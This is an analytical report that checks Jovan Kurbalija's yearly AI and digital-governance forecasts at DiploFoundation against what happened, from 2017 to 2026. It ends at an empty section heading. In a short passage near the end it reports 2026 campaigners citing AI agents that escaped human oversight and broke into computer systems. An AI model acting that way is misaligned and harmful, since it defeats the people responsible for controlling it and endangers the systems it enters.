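# Jovan Kurbalija's annual AI and digital governance forecasts at DiploFoundation

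## What are Kurbalija's annual forecasts, and how are they made?

Jovan Kurbalija is the founder and director of DiploFoundation (Diplo), a Geneva-based organisation that trains diplomats. He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a centre for digital policy discussion that Diplo runs with Swiss support. Every January he gives a public online talk about what he expects in digital policy over the coming year, and artificial intelligence now takes up most of the talk. The Digital Watch observatory (dig.watch) follows digital policy through the year and publishes the forecasts and session reports.

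Many of the forecasts concern three UN processes. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in 2003 and 2005, set the terms for the UN's work on the internet, and member states reviewed its results in 2025. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which grew out of that summit, is the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy. The Global Digital Compact is the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. Kurbalija has also worked on these issues at the UN. In the January 2025 session (Digital Watch, 2025), he recalled his part in the Working Group on Internet Governance and in a later high-level panel, where he proposed that the IGF run a help desk for governments.

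### From 2011 to the ten headings of 2026

Digital Watch's *12 digital governance and diplomacy trends of 2023* (2023) is labelled the "13th annual prediction" and lists an edition for every year back to 2011. By that count, the January 2026 forecast was the sixteenth. Kurbalija gave a rougher figure in January 2025, when he told listeners that he had been doing this for ten years.

Diplo's digital policy researchers, not Kurbalija, wrote one edition, the forecast for 2019, following a tradition that Diplo (2024) credits to its founding director. They chose ten areas, from data governance to digital identities, and put AI fourth, under the heading "Maturing beyond hype". The accuracy of the 2019 list is therefore part of Diplo's record and isn't evidence about Kurbalija's own judgement.

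AI has become more prominent in the forecasts' headings since 2023. That year's forecast had twelve trends, and AI shared the first, on technologies, with the metaverse, blockchain and quantum computing. AI governance came eleventh in the Digital Watch newsletter version. Diplo's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024* (2024) advertised the next year's event, and AI has been in the event's title ever since. Kurbalija divided the 2025 talk into two parts, the first on what Donald Trump would do on returning to the White House on 20 January and the second on the rest of the year.

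The 2026 forecast has ten headings: technology, geostrategy, governance, security, human rights, economy, standards, content, development and environment. Kurbalija said in the January 2026 session that these had been the structure for "the last definitely six years", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026). That does not match the twelve trends of 2023 or the twelve topics he announced in 2025, but geopolitics, security, human rights, the economy, standards and content recur in all three years.

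### The yearly cycle

Kurbalija explained the process in January 2025. He starts with a talk and follows it with a longer written text that gives his reasons. Diplo then tracks events during the year and, at the end, compares them with his January predictions. His slide had a prediction and a later reflection for each of the twelve topics.

The forecasts draw largely on Diplo's own material. In Digital Watch's *Weekly #244 Looking ahead* (2026), which contains the written 2026 forecast, the editors say they drew on a year of Digital Watch coverage and on professional experience. Kurbalija adds long historical comparisons. He based his forecast of continuity under Trump on a claim that US technology policy has favoured private business since 1875, with a single exception in 1912, after the Titanic sank. He also uses counts from Diplo's AI system, which tracks how often the media mention three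 kinds of AI risk: extinction risks to humanity's survival, existing risks to jobs, schooling and media, and exclusion risks, which arise when a few companies monopolise knowledge. He concluded from these counts and from policy documents that attention had shifted from survival to jobs and schooling. Such counts measure what people write about, so they cannot show how large any of the dangers is.

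The written texts are harder to find than the talks. The 2024 text apparently came out before Kurbalija's talk on 11 January, since Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #141* (2024), dated 10 January, refers readers to it, but it has not been found. For 2025 he promised a "substantiated prediction" the next day, but several searches did not find it, so the transcript is the fullest record of that year's forecast.

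The available 2026 text is milder than the talk and much shorter, at fewer than a thousand words against roughly 6,500. In the talk, Kurbalija was willing to bet that small language models would run on a mobile phone during 2026, but the text mentions only corporate and institutional servers. The text also omits his warning of "techno-slavery", in which people hand over their knowledge to large AI systems and lose the power to choose. It is unclear whether the forecast is Kurbalija's or Diplo's. The newsletter's editors present it as "our annual outlook" with insights from the executive director, but a year earlier Kurbalija had told a questioner that there was "no Diplo view" on policy, because Diplo's people are teachers and cannot also be preachers.

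Diplo revisits its forecast topics during the year, but without scoring its predictions. In *Tech Continuity in President Trump's First 100 Days* (2025), an article for the internet industry website CircleID, Kurbalija counted 9 technology orders among Trump's first 139 executive orders and argued that continuity had prevailed. He had forecast continuity in January, but the article does not mention that forecast. Digital Watch's *Trump and tech*, a report on a Diplo discussion of the same hundred days, also covers continuity without assessing any prediction.

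The omission matters because one of his predictions was wrong. In January he named three possible orders on cryptocurrency: one to create a national reserve, one to guarantee the industry access to banks and one to set up a crypto council. He predicted that Trump would sign only the order for the council, since the other two meant intervening in the financial system. In the article he reported that Trump had signed an order on 6 March establishing a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, but he didn't mention that he had predicted otherwise.

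Digital Watch's *2023 Recap of AI developments* is the closest thing to the promised year-end comparison. Its list of topics mirrors the January 2023 forecast, including the phrase "Less hype, more impact" for technologies. The overview does not grade the forecast or identify which expectations failed. A search found no similar review of 2024. For 2026, Kurbalija promised that Digital Watch would monitor the questions monthly, perhaps weekly, and the moderator invited the audience to add their own, such as whether the AI bubble would burst. It is unclear whether the monthly checks took place.

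Other institutes do publish a score. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, began its forecasts for 2025 by scoring those for 2024. In ECFR's *2025*, its analysts gave themselves 7 out of 10, admitted that they had expected Joe Biden to keep the presidency, and said they would now concentrate on predictions with clear yes-or-no outcomes. A score that analysts give themselves deserves some suspicion, but readers can at least dispute it item by item.

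### Why Kurbalija finds digital governance easy to predict

In the 2023 forecast, Kurbalija looked back over twelve editions and argued that digital governance is rather easy to predict because it changes much more slowly than digital technology. He allowed for a few "policy earthquakes", including Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance and the digital side of the war in Ukraine. Otherwise, he said, change had been slow because technology companies lobbied for the status quo and governments were timid, as critics attacked almost any attempt to regulate the sector, including reasonable ones.

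The argument is plausible, and it lowers the value of a good record. Suppose a rule changes in one year out of ten. A forecaster who predicts "no change" every January will be right nine times in ten but will tell readers nothing they couldn't learn from last year's rulebook. The one miss will come in the year when a warning would have been useful. Both of the exceptions Kurbalija names are cases like this.

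The diplomatic calendar makes some forecasts easier still. CircleID's *2025 Cheat Sheet for Digital and Internet Governance* (2022) predicted that UN members would decide the future of WSIS and the IGF in 2025, because the UN had already scheduled the review. Such a forecast is useful to a small ministry planning its travel, but it takes little foresight compared with predicting what the negotiators will agree on.

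Kurbalija did not expect prediction to stay easy. He wrote in the same 2023 text that digital governance would speed up "for the first time in decades". CircleID's *Digital Governance in 2023* (2023) explains his reasoning more fully. He argued that companies now had an interest in international rules because differing national rules complicate compliance, and that governments had become less hesitant after the pandemic. He expected an upgrade of the "1998 deals", his name for arrangements from that year that still shape the field. These include the founding of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, and the World Trade Organization's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions. If he was right that governance would speed up, twelve years of easy predictions are a poor guide to the accuracy of later ones.

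### What a checkable forecast needs

Checking a forecast requires an event, a date by which it should happen, and a measure for deciding whether it did. When a forecast states all three, or the context supplies them, this report gives it one of four verdicts. Diplo publishes no verdicts of its own.

- **Right**: the event happened, in time and on the scale that Kurbalija described.
- **Partly right**: some of it happened, or it happened late or in a weaker form.
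- **Wrong**: it did not happen, or the opposite did.
- **Not testable**: no outcome would have contradicted the forecast.

In early December a forecast for 2026 still has a few weeks to come true, so any verdict on it is provisional.

Some of Kurbalija's forecasts are easier to check than others. In January 2025 he bet that one of Trump's first executive orders would revoke Biden's order on AI, which anyone could check against the public record on inauguration day or shortly after. In January 2026 he said, "Tech issues will become security issues." That forecast is harder to check because it gives no date beyond the year and nothing to count.

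Kurbalija has a serious argument for the second statement. He starts from the three pillars on which the UN and regional organisations have traditionally rested: security, economic development and human rights. He thinks that human rights are shrinking while the other two merge into "economic security", so that governments treat access to rare earths or large AI models as a matter of national defence. In the written version, he treats the merger as having already happened and forecasts that it will accelerate in 2026. In the talk, he said the shift had begun over the previous two years. Diplo's researchers had already included "Security will be omnipresent" among their headings for 2019. The forecast may well be right about where policy is heading, but the verdict is "not testable" because a single new export control would confirm it and no event could refute it. A testable version might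 have been that more governments would restrict exports of AI chips on security grounds in December 2026 than in January.

Forecasts without dates are hard to judge, even when they concern concrete events. Kurbalija made the crypto bet while discussing what Trump would do on 20 January, but he did not say whether it covered only that day or the whole presidency. The reserve order came in March, so the bet was wrong if it covered the whole presidency, though he could argue that it covered only 20 January.

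In his 2025 and 2026 talks, Kurbalija describes the likelihood of his forecasts with phrases such as "my bet", "most likely" and "slight possibility", and gives no numerical probabilities. Sometimes the phrases suggest different likelihoods for the same event. In 2026 he said that it was no longer unthinkable for a country to lose its place in the domain name system, that he did not think it would happen, and that it was a possibility. If he gave numerical probabilities, readers could check over several years whether events he put at 70 per cent happened about seven times in ten. They can't tell from a phrase like "my bet" whether he is overconfident or too cautious.

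A good part of the material is advice, which cannot come true or fail. The written 2026 entries on standards, development and environment recommend making AI platforms interoperable so that users can move between them, investing in schools and local knowledge, and asking whether huge data centres are necessary, but they name no event. The advice also tends to match what Diplo does. Kurbalija recommends that organisations build their own small AI systems, Diplo has built one, and the moderator used the section on standards to promote Diplo's course on building them. This does not make the advice bad, but when he forecasts that small local systems will spread, he is predicting the success of something he advocates.

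### Which record to quote

Digital Watch's session reports are a weak source for what Kurbalija said. Diplo began using AI to report on meetings in 2023, with a pilot at a UN Security Council event in May and then at that year's IGF (Diplo, 2025). It has since used AI to report on its own forecast sessions. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024) opens with a disclaimer that the DiploAI system generates the material automatically from the recording and that Diplo cannot guarantee its accuracy.

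The summary of the 8 January 2025 session wrongly refers to a "hypothetical Trump presidency", two months after Trump won the election and twelve days before he took office. It also lists "agreement points", although the session had only one main speaker. The 2026 summary ends with a forecast that the next two years will be critical for AI. Kurbalija made no such forecast in the transcript, so anyone quoting the summary would attribute a software-generated forecast to him.

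The transcripts are much better, but they are also machine-made and need some care. The 2025 transcript lists "GDPR", the EU's data protection law, among the things diplomats negotiated in 2024, where Kurbalija almost certainly meant the Global Digital Compact. The 2026 transcript attributes a long question about the economy to him, although the speaker ends by asking "Jovan" for his view. Kurbalija or his colleagues wrote the written forecasts themselves, but did not always finish them. The 2023 text on Digital Watch still has "XXX" in place of the number of submarine cables and cites "XYZ" as its source on internet shutdowns.

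## What did the forecasts up to 2024 say, and what came true?

### 2017 to 2019

In his forecast for 2017, which HuffPost (2017) carried, Kurbalija expected the UN Group of Governmental Experts to present a report to the General Assembly that September. The group, in which specialists from 25 countries discussed how states should behave in cyberspace, could not agree on a report, as he acknowledged a year later in CircleID's *A Tipping Point for the Internet*, so the forecast was wrong. He also expected the EU's Court of Justice to decide in the first half of the year whether Uber was a transport company or an online service. This was partly right, because the court ruled that year that Uber was a transport company, but not until December. The US government had just given up its oversight of the internet's central registers of names and numbers, and he thought the incoming Trump administration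 was unlikely to reverse this, which it did not do.

For 2018, Kurbalija predicted a "tipping point" for the internet. He warned that without policy decisions it could break up into national and commercial internets, but he also wrote that progress and retreat were equally possible. The claim cannot be tested because, as Anthony Rutkowski pointed out in a comment under the article, it is unclear what "the internet" meant here or why it had reached a tipping point.

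The list beneath that headline was more precise. After the experts' failure, Kurbalija expected governments to look for a new forum on cybersecurity, and he named five candidates, including a sixth expert group and a working group open to all states. Digital Watch (2019) reported that the General Assembly approved both in December 2018, the expert group on a US proposal and the working group on a Russian one. The forecast was right, although naming five candidates made that more likely. He also expected some countries to write e-commerce rules among themselves, since the World Trade Organization (WTO) had failed to agree on negotiations. In January 2019, a few weeks after the forecast year ended, 76 WTO members said they intended to start such talks.

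Diplo's researchers wrote the 2019 list. Under the heading "Hardware is back", they expected countries to move towards making their own microchips as chips became more important. Governments did, but the big spending programmes came about three years later, so the forecast was partly right for 2019.

### Technology in 2023

Kurbalija expected 2023 to be a quiet year for technology. A year earlier, companies had promised Web 3.0, a decentralised web combining virtual worlds, blockchain and AI, but most of the enthusiasm had faded by December. He saw nothing to replace it at CES, the January electronics fair in Las Vegas, where he noticed mainly bigger screens. In CircleID he added that a recession was possible and that investors looking for safety were unlikely to choose digital ventures. He thought a lull would help by giving governments time to discuss rules and engineers time to set standards.

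The predicted lull did not come. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and *Situational Context*, a personal account of the period, says many people expected GPT-5 within the year. In an Associated Press review in Newsday, the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li called 2023 "an inflection moment". The Conversation's *ChatGPT turns 1* reported that OpenAI claimed 100 million weekly users by the chatbot's first anniversary and that venture funding for AI start-ups was booming.

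Kurbalija did make an exception for AI, writing that it alone had kept "steady momentum" and mentioning the attention ChatGPT had attracted. But he was wrong to treat AI as one technology among several and judge the year by the others. A consumer gadget fair was also a poor place to look for the next big thing, ChatGPT, which had appeared on the web about five weeks before the fair opened.

Kurbalija came closer on how people would use AI. He correctly saw that organisations would have trouble adapting to it, but underestimated how long that would last. He relied on the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", in which a new technology passes through inflated hopes and disappointment before it does useful work. He thought AI might skip the disappointment and would have to move to productive use in 2023, which would take changes in organisation and management more than better technology. Employees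 at every level began to use chatbots that year. But Digital Watch reported in January 2024 that only a fraction of the 2,800 executives Deloitte surveyed felt highly prepared for generative AI, with gaps in skills, governance and risk management. *In 2024, artificial intelligence was all about putting AI tools to work* (2024), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, placed the shift to practical use a year later than Kurbalija had.

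In Digital Watch, Kurbalija predicted that the metaverse would have a year of "background developments and regrouping ahead of future growth". Meta had by then cut its target for monthly users of Horizon Worlds, its virtual-world platform, from 500,000 to 280,000, and had fewer than 200,000. Only 9 per cent of the platform's spaces had more than 50 visitors. Kurbalija called the slowdown temporary because large companies were still investing and a generation of gamers was growing up. Digital Economy Dispatches' *The 2023 Digital Year in Review* (2023) mentions continuing metaverse investment in a year that AI dominated, which fits the prediction of background developments. Kurbalija gave no date for the future growth, so a lack of growth can't show that this part of the forecast was wrong.

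He expected a "quantum winter" in which investors would become less enthusiastic about quantum computing. He took the phrase from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who had called the field a bubble that would eventually burst. Four years earlier, Diplo's own researchers had forecast that quantum computing would "gain momentum". Neither forecast included a figure. Kurbalija did not say how far investment would have to fall, or for how long, to count as a winter, and without investment data this report cannot judge whether his forecast came true.

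### Governance and geopolitics in 2023

Kurbalija's most ambitious forecast about governments was that digital governance would speed up. In May, Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #110* (2023) described a week in which policymakers proposed new laws and strategies and opened consultations on others. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Days later, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed the risks of the most advanced models. The G7 countries also agreed on 11 guiding principles for AI, which Silicon Scotland cited as a sign of that year's growing international cooperation.

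Kurbalija saw "a good chance" that the EU would adopt its AI Act, a law that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, in early 2024. Negotiators announced a political agreement on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, though officials were still finalising the legal text in January, according to Bird & Bird's *Connected* (2024). Parliament approved the Act in March and the member states gave final approval in May. That is close enough to count the forecast as right, given that he made it more than a year ahead.

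Kurbalija correctly predicted that governments would move quickly, but he was wrong about why. He had expected them to catch up while technology paused, but technology sped up and they hurried to keep pace. In the *Transatlantic Technology Policy Pipeline 2024*, German Marshall Fund analysts reviewed their own predictions for 2023. They judged their forecast of progress on AI rules largely correct but admitted that they had underestimated how widespread the policy debate would become.

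The acceleration was also uneven. It produced principles, a summit and a US order that the next president could cancel, while the older institutions moved at their usual pace. Kurbalija called these older institutions the "1998 deals". He included ICANN, the WTO's moratorium and two UN processes. One was the discussions on information security that led to the expert groups. The other was WSIS, which the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, decided in November 1998 to host. Kurbalija credited these arrangements with supporting the internet's growth from 147 million users to 5.4 billion.

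He expected an upgrade "over the next few years" because of demand for a body that could make decisions or recommendations (possibly a stronger IGF), a global approach to data, more inclusive cybersecurity talks, and trade rules that did not fragment. The preparations went as he expected. DENIC's *Q4/2023*, a quarterly review from the registry of Germany's .de domain, lists the IGF, the Global Digital Compact and the WSIS review among the main topics of late 2023. In 2025 UN members agreed to replace their temporary cybersecurity groups with a permanent forum, and in December they made the IGF permanent. However, they gave the IGF no power to make binding decisions, no global rules on data followed, and in 2024 trade ministers only extended the existing moratorium on customs duties. The forecast was partly right, because governments renewed most of the 1998 arrangements but did not redesign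 them.

Kurbalija also expected a joint push by India, Brazil and South Africa, three democracies that would chair the G20 in turn from 2023 to 2025. He thought they could link development, democracy and diplomacy, and he expected the first tangible results under India's presidency. India did succeed in promoting digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for such things as identity and payments. Matthan (2023), in *Looking Back on 2023*, described 2023 as the year when this infrastructure gained global prominence. But this was mainly an Indian campaign, and Teevan (2024), in *2024*, concluded that Western countries and China still dominated the debate on AI and digital governance. Kurbalija assumed too readily that the three countries would use their consecutive presidencies to act together.

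The geopolitical forecasts were safer. He expected tension over submarine cables, chips and TikTok, and there was trouble over all three. In February 2023, Taiwan's Matsu islands lost both cables connecting them to the main island. That October, the US government tightened its limits on chip exports to China. The Internet Governance Project's *Here's why 2023 wasn't a happy new year* (2023) describes how the project's researchers disputed TikTok's supposed threat to US security, and how senators cited their study in debates.

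Kurbalija's forecast about Chinese chips was partly right. In January 2023 he wrote that China would need years to master the production of advanced processors. Later that year Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made seven-nanometre chip, though China still trailed the leading manufacturers. According to the machine-generated report of his January 2024 session in Digital Watch, he said the chip had surprised everyone, since people had expected it to take three or four years.

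The Digital Watch newsletter version was firmer, giving mid-2023 as the expected date for the treaties to implement an international tax deal. Countries had agreed in outline to tax large technology companies where their users are and to set a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. The forecast was wrong, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which ran the talks, did not publish the main text until October, and some countries still objected to parts of it.

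### 2024

Kurbalija expected 2024 to be a year of preparation for decisive choices later. Teevan was more hopeful and thought meaningful international cooperation might begin that year. UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in August, with most of its duties starting later. These could be seen as either decisive choices or preparation for them, and Kurbalija's forecast fits both readings, so it cannot be tested.

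Kurbalija correctly expected attention to turn to AI's everyday effects. ABC News, for example, reported that a company used a chatbot to draft employment contracts for workers in Turkey and India, and that video game performers went on strike in July partly because they feared AI could turn one recorded performance into many.

He also expected EU rules to keep influencing other countries, as the EU's data protection law had done, and thought tension with large technology companies was more likely than a collision. An early case was the AI treaty being negotiated at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #142* (2024) reported that the United States wanted to leave private companies out of the treaty and that the European Commission objected. The final treaty lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, so the EU got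 only part of what it wanted. "Continued influence" could describe that result or a much weaker one, and Kurbalija offered no way to measure influence.

Kurbalija expected deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people, to harm the 2024 elections, and thought people would produce more of them that year than detection tools could catch. He was more optimistic about cyberattacks, where he put the balance at 60 to 40 in favour of detection and prevention. Many people shared his worry about elections. GZERO Media's *The world of AI in 2024* noted that more than 40 countries would vote that year and that AI had not yet disrupted an election. In January, voters in New Hampshire received deepfake calls that imitated Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary.

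These cases confirm that campaigns and tricksters used the technology, but not that it harmed the elections. Establishing harm would require knowing how many voters saw the fakes, how many believed them and whether any changed their vote. We can't learn this from a count of fakes, so the forecast's central claim remains unresolved here.

Kurbalija was right that the contest over chips would continue. New Dutch restrictions on exports of chipmaking equipment took effect on the first day of the year, and the US extended its own controls again in December. Nvidia was preparing a weaker processor for China to comply with the US rules, while public tender documents showed that dozens of Chinese entities, including military and government bodies, had bought its restricted chips anyway. Kurbalija also said that Gulf states were closing the technology gap fast, but the evidence in the session report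 is their large orders from Nvidia, and buying processors is much easier than making them.

His last forecast was that good small datasets would become the scarce resource in AI. He argued that communities and companies could now afford to train small models of their own, and that some language models already ran on notebook computers. He also expected the largest companies to soon exhaust the data available to them. The forecast was partly right. Training did get cheaper for some developers, and in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost less than $6 million. But in the session where he made the forecast, Kurbalija also described a "major competition for computational power". The two claims are compatible if the forecast applies to small models and the competition to the most advanced ones, but in that case data had not replaced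 computing power as the scarce resource across the field.

### The verdicts for 2023 and 2024

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Quiet year for technology | GPT-4 and an AI investment boom | Wrong |
| 2023 | Metaverse regroups, then grows | Investment continued; growth has no date | Partly right |
| 2023 | "Quantum winter" | No threshold given; no investment data | Open |
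| 2023 | AI moves to productive use | Wide use, but many firms unready | Partly right |
| 2023 | China needs years for advanced chips | Seven-nanometre chip in 2023, still behind the leaders | Partly right |
| 2023 | Governance speeds up | US order, Bletchley summit, EU deal | Right |
| 2023 | EU adopts AI Act in early 2024 | Parliament in March, member states in May | Right |
| 2023 | Upgrade of the "1998 deals" | Mostly renewed, not redesigned | Partly right |
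| 2023 | Joint push by India, Brazil and South Africa | India succeeded largely alone | Partly right |
| 2023 | Tension over cables, chips and TikTok | All three caused disputes or disruption | Right |
| 2023 | Tax treaties ready by mid-2023 | Main text in October, still contested | Wrong |
| 2024 | Year prepares later decisions | Fits almost any outcome | Not testable |
| 2024 | Attention to everyday effects | Focus on AI at work | Right |
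| 2024 | EU rules keep their influence abroad | No measure given | Not testable |
| 2024 | Deepfakes harm elections | Fakes appeared; effect on votes unsettled | Open |
| 2024 | Contest over chips | More controls, and ways around them | Right |
| 2024 | Cheap training makes small datasets scarce | Cheaper training, but computing power still contested | Partly right |

### Institutions against technology

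Forecasts about institutions and geopolitics did better than those about technology. Of the seven that were testable, four were right, two partly right and one wrong. None of the five testable technology forecasts was fully right. These numbers are small, and a different selection from Kurbalija's lists would change them somewhat. The institutional forecasts were also easier, because several predicted only that an existing dispute would continue, which fits his view that digital governance changes slowly. In 2023 he wrongly made a similar assumption about technology when he took one slow January as a guide to the year.

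In his institutional forecasts, Kurbalija was better at naming the issues governments would take up than at saying when they would agree. He correctly expected new cybersecurity talks in 2018 and faster work on AI rules in 2023. But the experts' report he expected in September 2017 never appeared, and the tax treaties missed their mid-2023 date. Both forecasts repeated official timetables, which show when negotiators hope to finish. The AI Act was the exception on timing, though he spoke only of "a good chance".

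## Were the 2025 and 2026 forecasts right about geopolitics and regulation?

### Continuity in US policy

On 8 January 2025, twelve days before Donald Trump returned to office, Kurbalija forecast "more of the same" in US technology policy, with a few twists. According to the transcript in Digital Watch, his main argument was that since an 1875 telegraph conference in St Petersburg, the United States had wanted business to lead in communications technology and government to play a limited role. He added that the existing arrangements suited US technology companies, so Trump had no reason to change them.

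Kurbalija calls the one exception to this record the "Titanic moment". In CircleID's *What Can We Learn From 160 Years of Tech Diplomacy at ITU?*, he writes that talks on radio rules had been stuck for a decade when the ship sank in 1912, and that the United States dropped its reluctance within months. He concludes that a crisis can make an unthinkable policy unavoidable, and he thought a similar digital crisis was not far away.

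The Radio Regulations, whose 110th anniversary CircleID marked, are actually six years older than the disaster. The US government also intervened at home more than once. Route Fifty's *IT policy in the U.S. goes back 100 years* (2009) lists the Radio Act of 1912, a radio commission in 1927 and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934. CircleID's *History of Disruptors* (2015) recounts that in the 1970s the FCC reserved data processing for the computer industry and the Justice Department challenged AT&T's telephone monopoly. These measures helped private competitors and made it easier for the internet to develop. So although Washington preferred business to lead, it often decided which businesses would do so.

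The 2025 forecast proved correct. Axios (2025) reported that Trump's two first-term AI orders had pursued policies similar to Biden's, and Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration's First Week Actions Signal Shift in Tech Policy* (2025) noted that he had left Biden's cybersecurity orders in force. In November, his allies in Congress again tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. By December, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent.

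Continuity has looked weaker since. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including two that work specifically on digital policy. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the administration then changed course after months of dismissing AI's risks to national security. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

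That scheme was voluntary and gave officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September the White House added another order and an accord with the industry. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This all fits the business-led tradition. But in December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

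Kurbalija's forecast was right for 2025, but his further prediction that the policy would not change under Trump's presidency now looks doubtful. The events of 2026 fit his account of how crises change policy better than they fit that prediction.

### The specific calls on Trump

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, as Kurbalija had predicted. This was easy to predict because Trump had campaigned on it. Kurbalija also expected a replacement order to stress innovation, skills and competitiveness. Within days, a new order called for an AI action plan with a pro-business agenda, and an order on AI education followed in April.

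Kurbalija correctly expected a crypto council but was wrong to rule out a national stockpile of digital assets. On 23 January, three days after taking office, Trump set up a working group on digital assets, chaired by his adviser on AI and crypto, according to Clifford Chance's *President Trump's first 7 days in office* (2025). TechTarget reported that the order told the group to evaluate a stockpile. In his CircleID review of the first hundred days, Kurbalija wrote that the order had "prohibited" the working group, when in fact it had created it.

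Kurbalija did not predict what would happen to TikTok. A law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the US service or close it by 19 January. Axios' *What we're watching on tech in Trump's first days* (2025) reported that the ban took effect that day. Trump then suspended enforcement for 75 days and kept extending the deadline. Kurbalija was more interested in the precedent, saying that if the US government could demand a local owner for TikTok, other countries could demand the same of Instagram and YouTube. He gave no date and named no country, so this forecast cannot be tested.

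Kurbalija saw only a "slight possibility" that Trump would revisit Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Congress left it unchanged in 2025. Trump had threatened in 2020 to veto a defence bill unless Congress repealed the provision, but RANE (2024), a risk analysis firm, had given a good reason to expect no change: he had since acquired his own platform, Truth Social, which benefits from it.

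Kurbalija's best forecast about US policy concerned digital taxes, an issue he said analysts of the new presidency were badly underestimating. Several countries had held back their own taxes while they waited for an international deal on taxing technology companies. After the talks missed another deadline in June 2024, Kurbalija expected more national taxes and a hostile US reaction. By April 2025, as he reported in CircleID, the administration was threatening to double taxes on companies from countries that taxed US firms. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

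Others also expected the wider conflict. After the 2024 election, Tech Policy Press' *The Techlash Will Not Disappear Under Trump 2.0* predicted aggressive US opposition to any foreign attempt to regulate American technology, but Kurbalija was more specific because he named the tax.

He also thought US antitrust cases would probably slow down. The government still took its case against Meta to trial but lost in November 2025, when a judge ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly in social networking. One trial isn't enough to show whether antitrust cases slowed down overall.

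### Trade and the UN in 2025

Kurbalija expected UN members to begin shaping a permanent cybersecurity mechanism before their temporary working group ended, most likely at its February session. They agreed on one in July. He was also right that the role of the Internet Governance Forum would be a central issue in the review of the World Summit on the Information Society. This was easy to predict because the forum's mandate was about to expire.

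He went further and said that the IGF's ability to produce outputs, including recommendations, would be "make or break" for many small and developing countries. He argued that these countries care more about having one place to take their problems than about whether governments or a mix of participants run the process. A diplomat from a small state had told him that he was one of 4,000 people at the IGF in Riyadh, but one of 193 at the UN in New York. UNDP's *Digital Development in 2026* (2026) records that the IGF gained permanent status that December. This secures the IGF's future but doesn't show whether it will become more useful to these countries.

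Kurbalija's trade forecast was wrong because he overestimated the pressure to finish the WTO's talks on e-commerce rules. He was right about the obstacles: the talks had run for five years, the United States had withdrawn its support, and Türkiye, Brazil and Indonesia had joined India and South Africa in raising objections. He still expected "some sort of closure", probably a weak agreement, because he thought the countries leading the talks had too much at stake to let them fail. Those countries already had a weak text, but adding it to the WTO's rules required consensus, and opponents were still blocking it at the end of 2025.

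### Was attention leaving extinction risk?

Kurbalija's three classes of AI risk (extinction, existing and exclusion) are partly a criticism of how others set priorities. In *How can we deal with AI risks?*, he had earlier sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive and how well people understood them, and complained of an "oversized focus" on the most distant. In the 2025 session he said that people had worried about what AI might do in 40 years and forgotten about the next few years.

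Besides Diplo's counts, Kurbalija pointed to a change in Sam Altman's tone as evidence that attention was shifting. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed a warning about extinction in 2023 but sounded calmer at Davos in January 2024. Kurbalija also compared the agendas of three summits. The Bletchley summit in November 2023 dealt mainly with extreme risks, the Seoul summit in May 2024 covered them less, and the Paris summit in February 2025 was to focus on development, open source and shared AI resources.

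Kurbalija's 2025 forecast was right about the Paris summit, though the summit's programme was already public when he spoke. Chatham House's *The world in 2025* (2024) had described the summit's theme as "public-interest" AI, and Vice President Vance questioned in his speech there whether safety rules served the public or the large companies asking for them. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, took inclusive growth and sustainability as its themes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same move away from safety and towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

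In 2026 the trend reversed, at least in Washington. Citing a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which usually deal with everyday harms, signed the letter. That month, according to Stanciuc (2026), Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill on emergency shutdown of AI, and another senator wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

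By December Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal centre limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Altman's tone had also changed. Hashim and colleagues reported that he and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had called for standards to keep people in control as superintelligence approaches.

Warnings and draft bills don't show how the whole debate divides between the three classes of risk. A new count by Diplo's method would help, but the classes can overlap. Kurbalija treated extinction risk as distant and as competing with present harms for attention. The campaigners of 2026, however, argued from present harms, such as models that escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems. Such an incident belongs under existing risks because it has happened, and under extinction risks because of what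 it might lead to.

### Regulating uses or models

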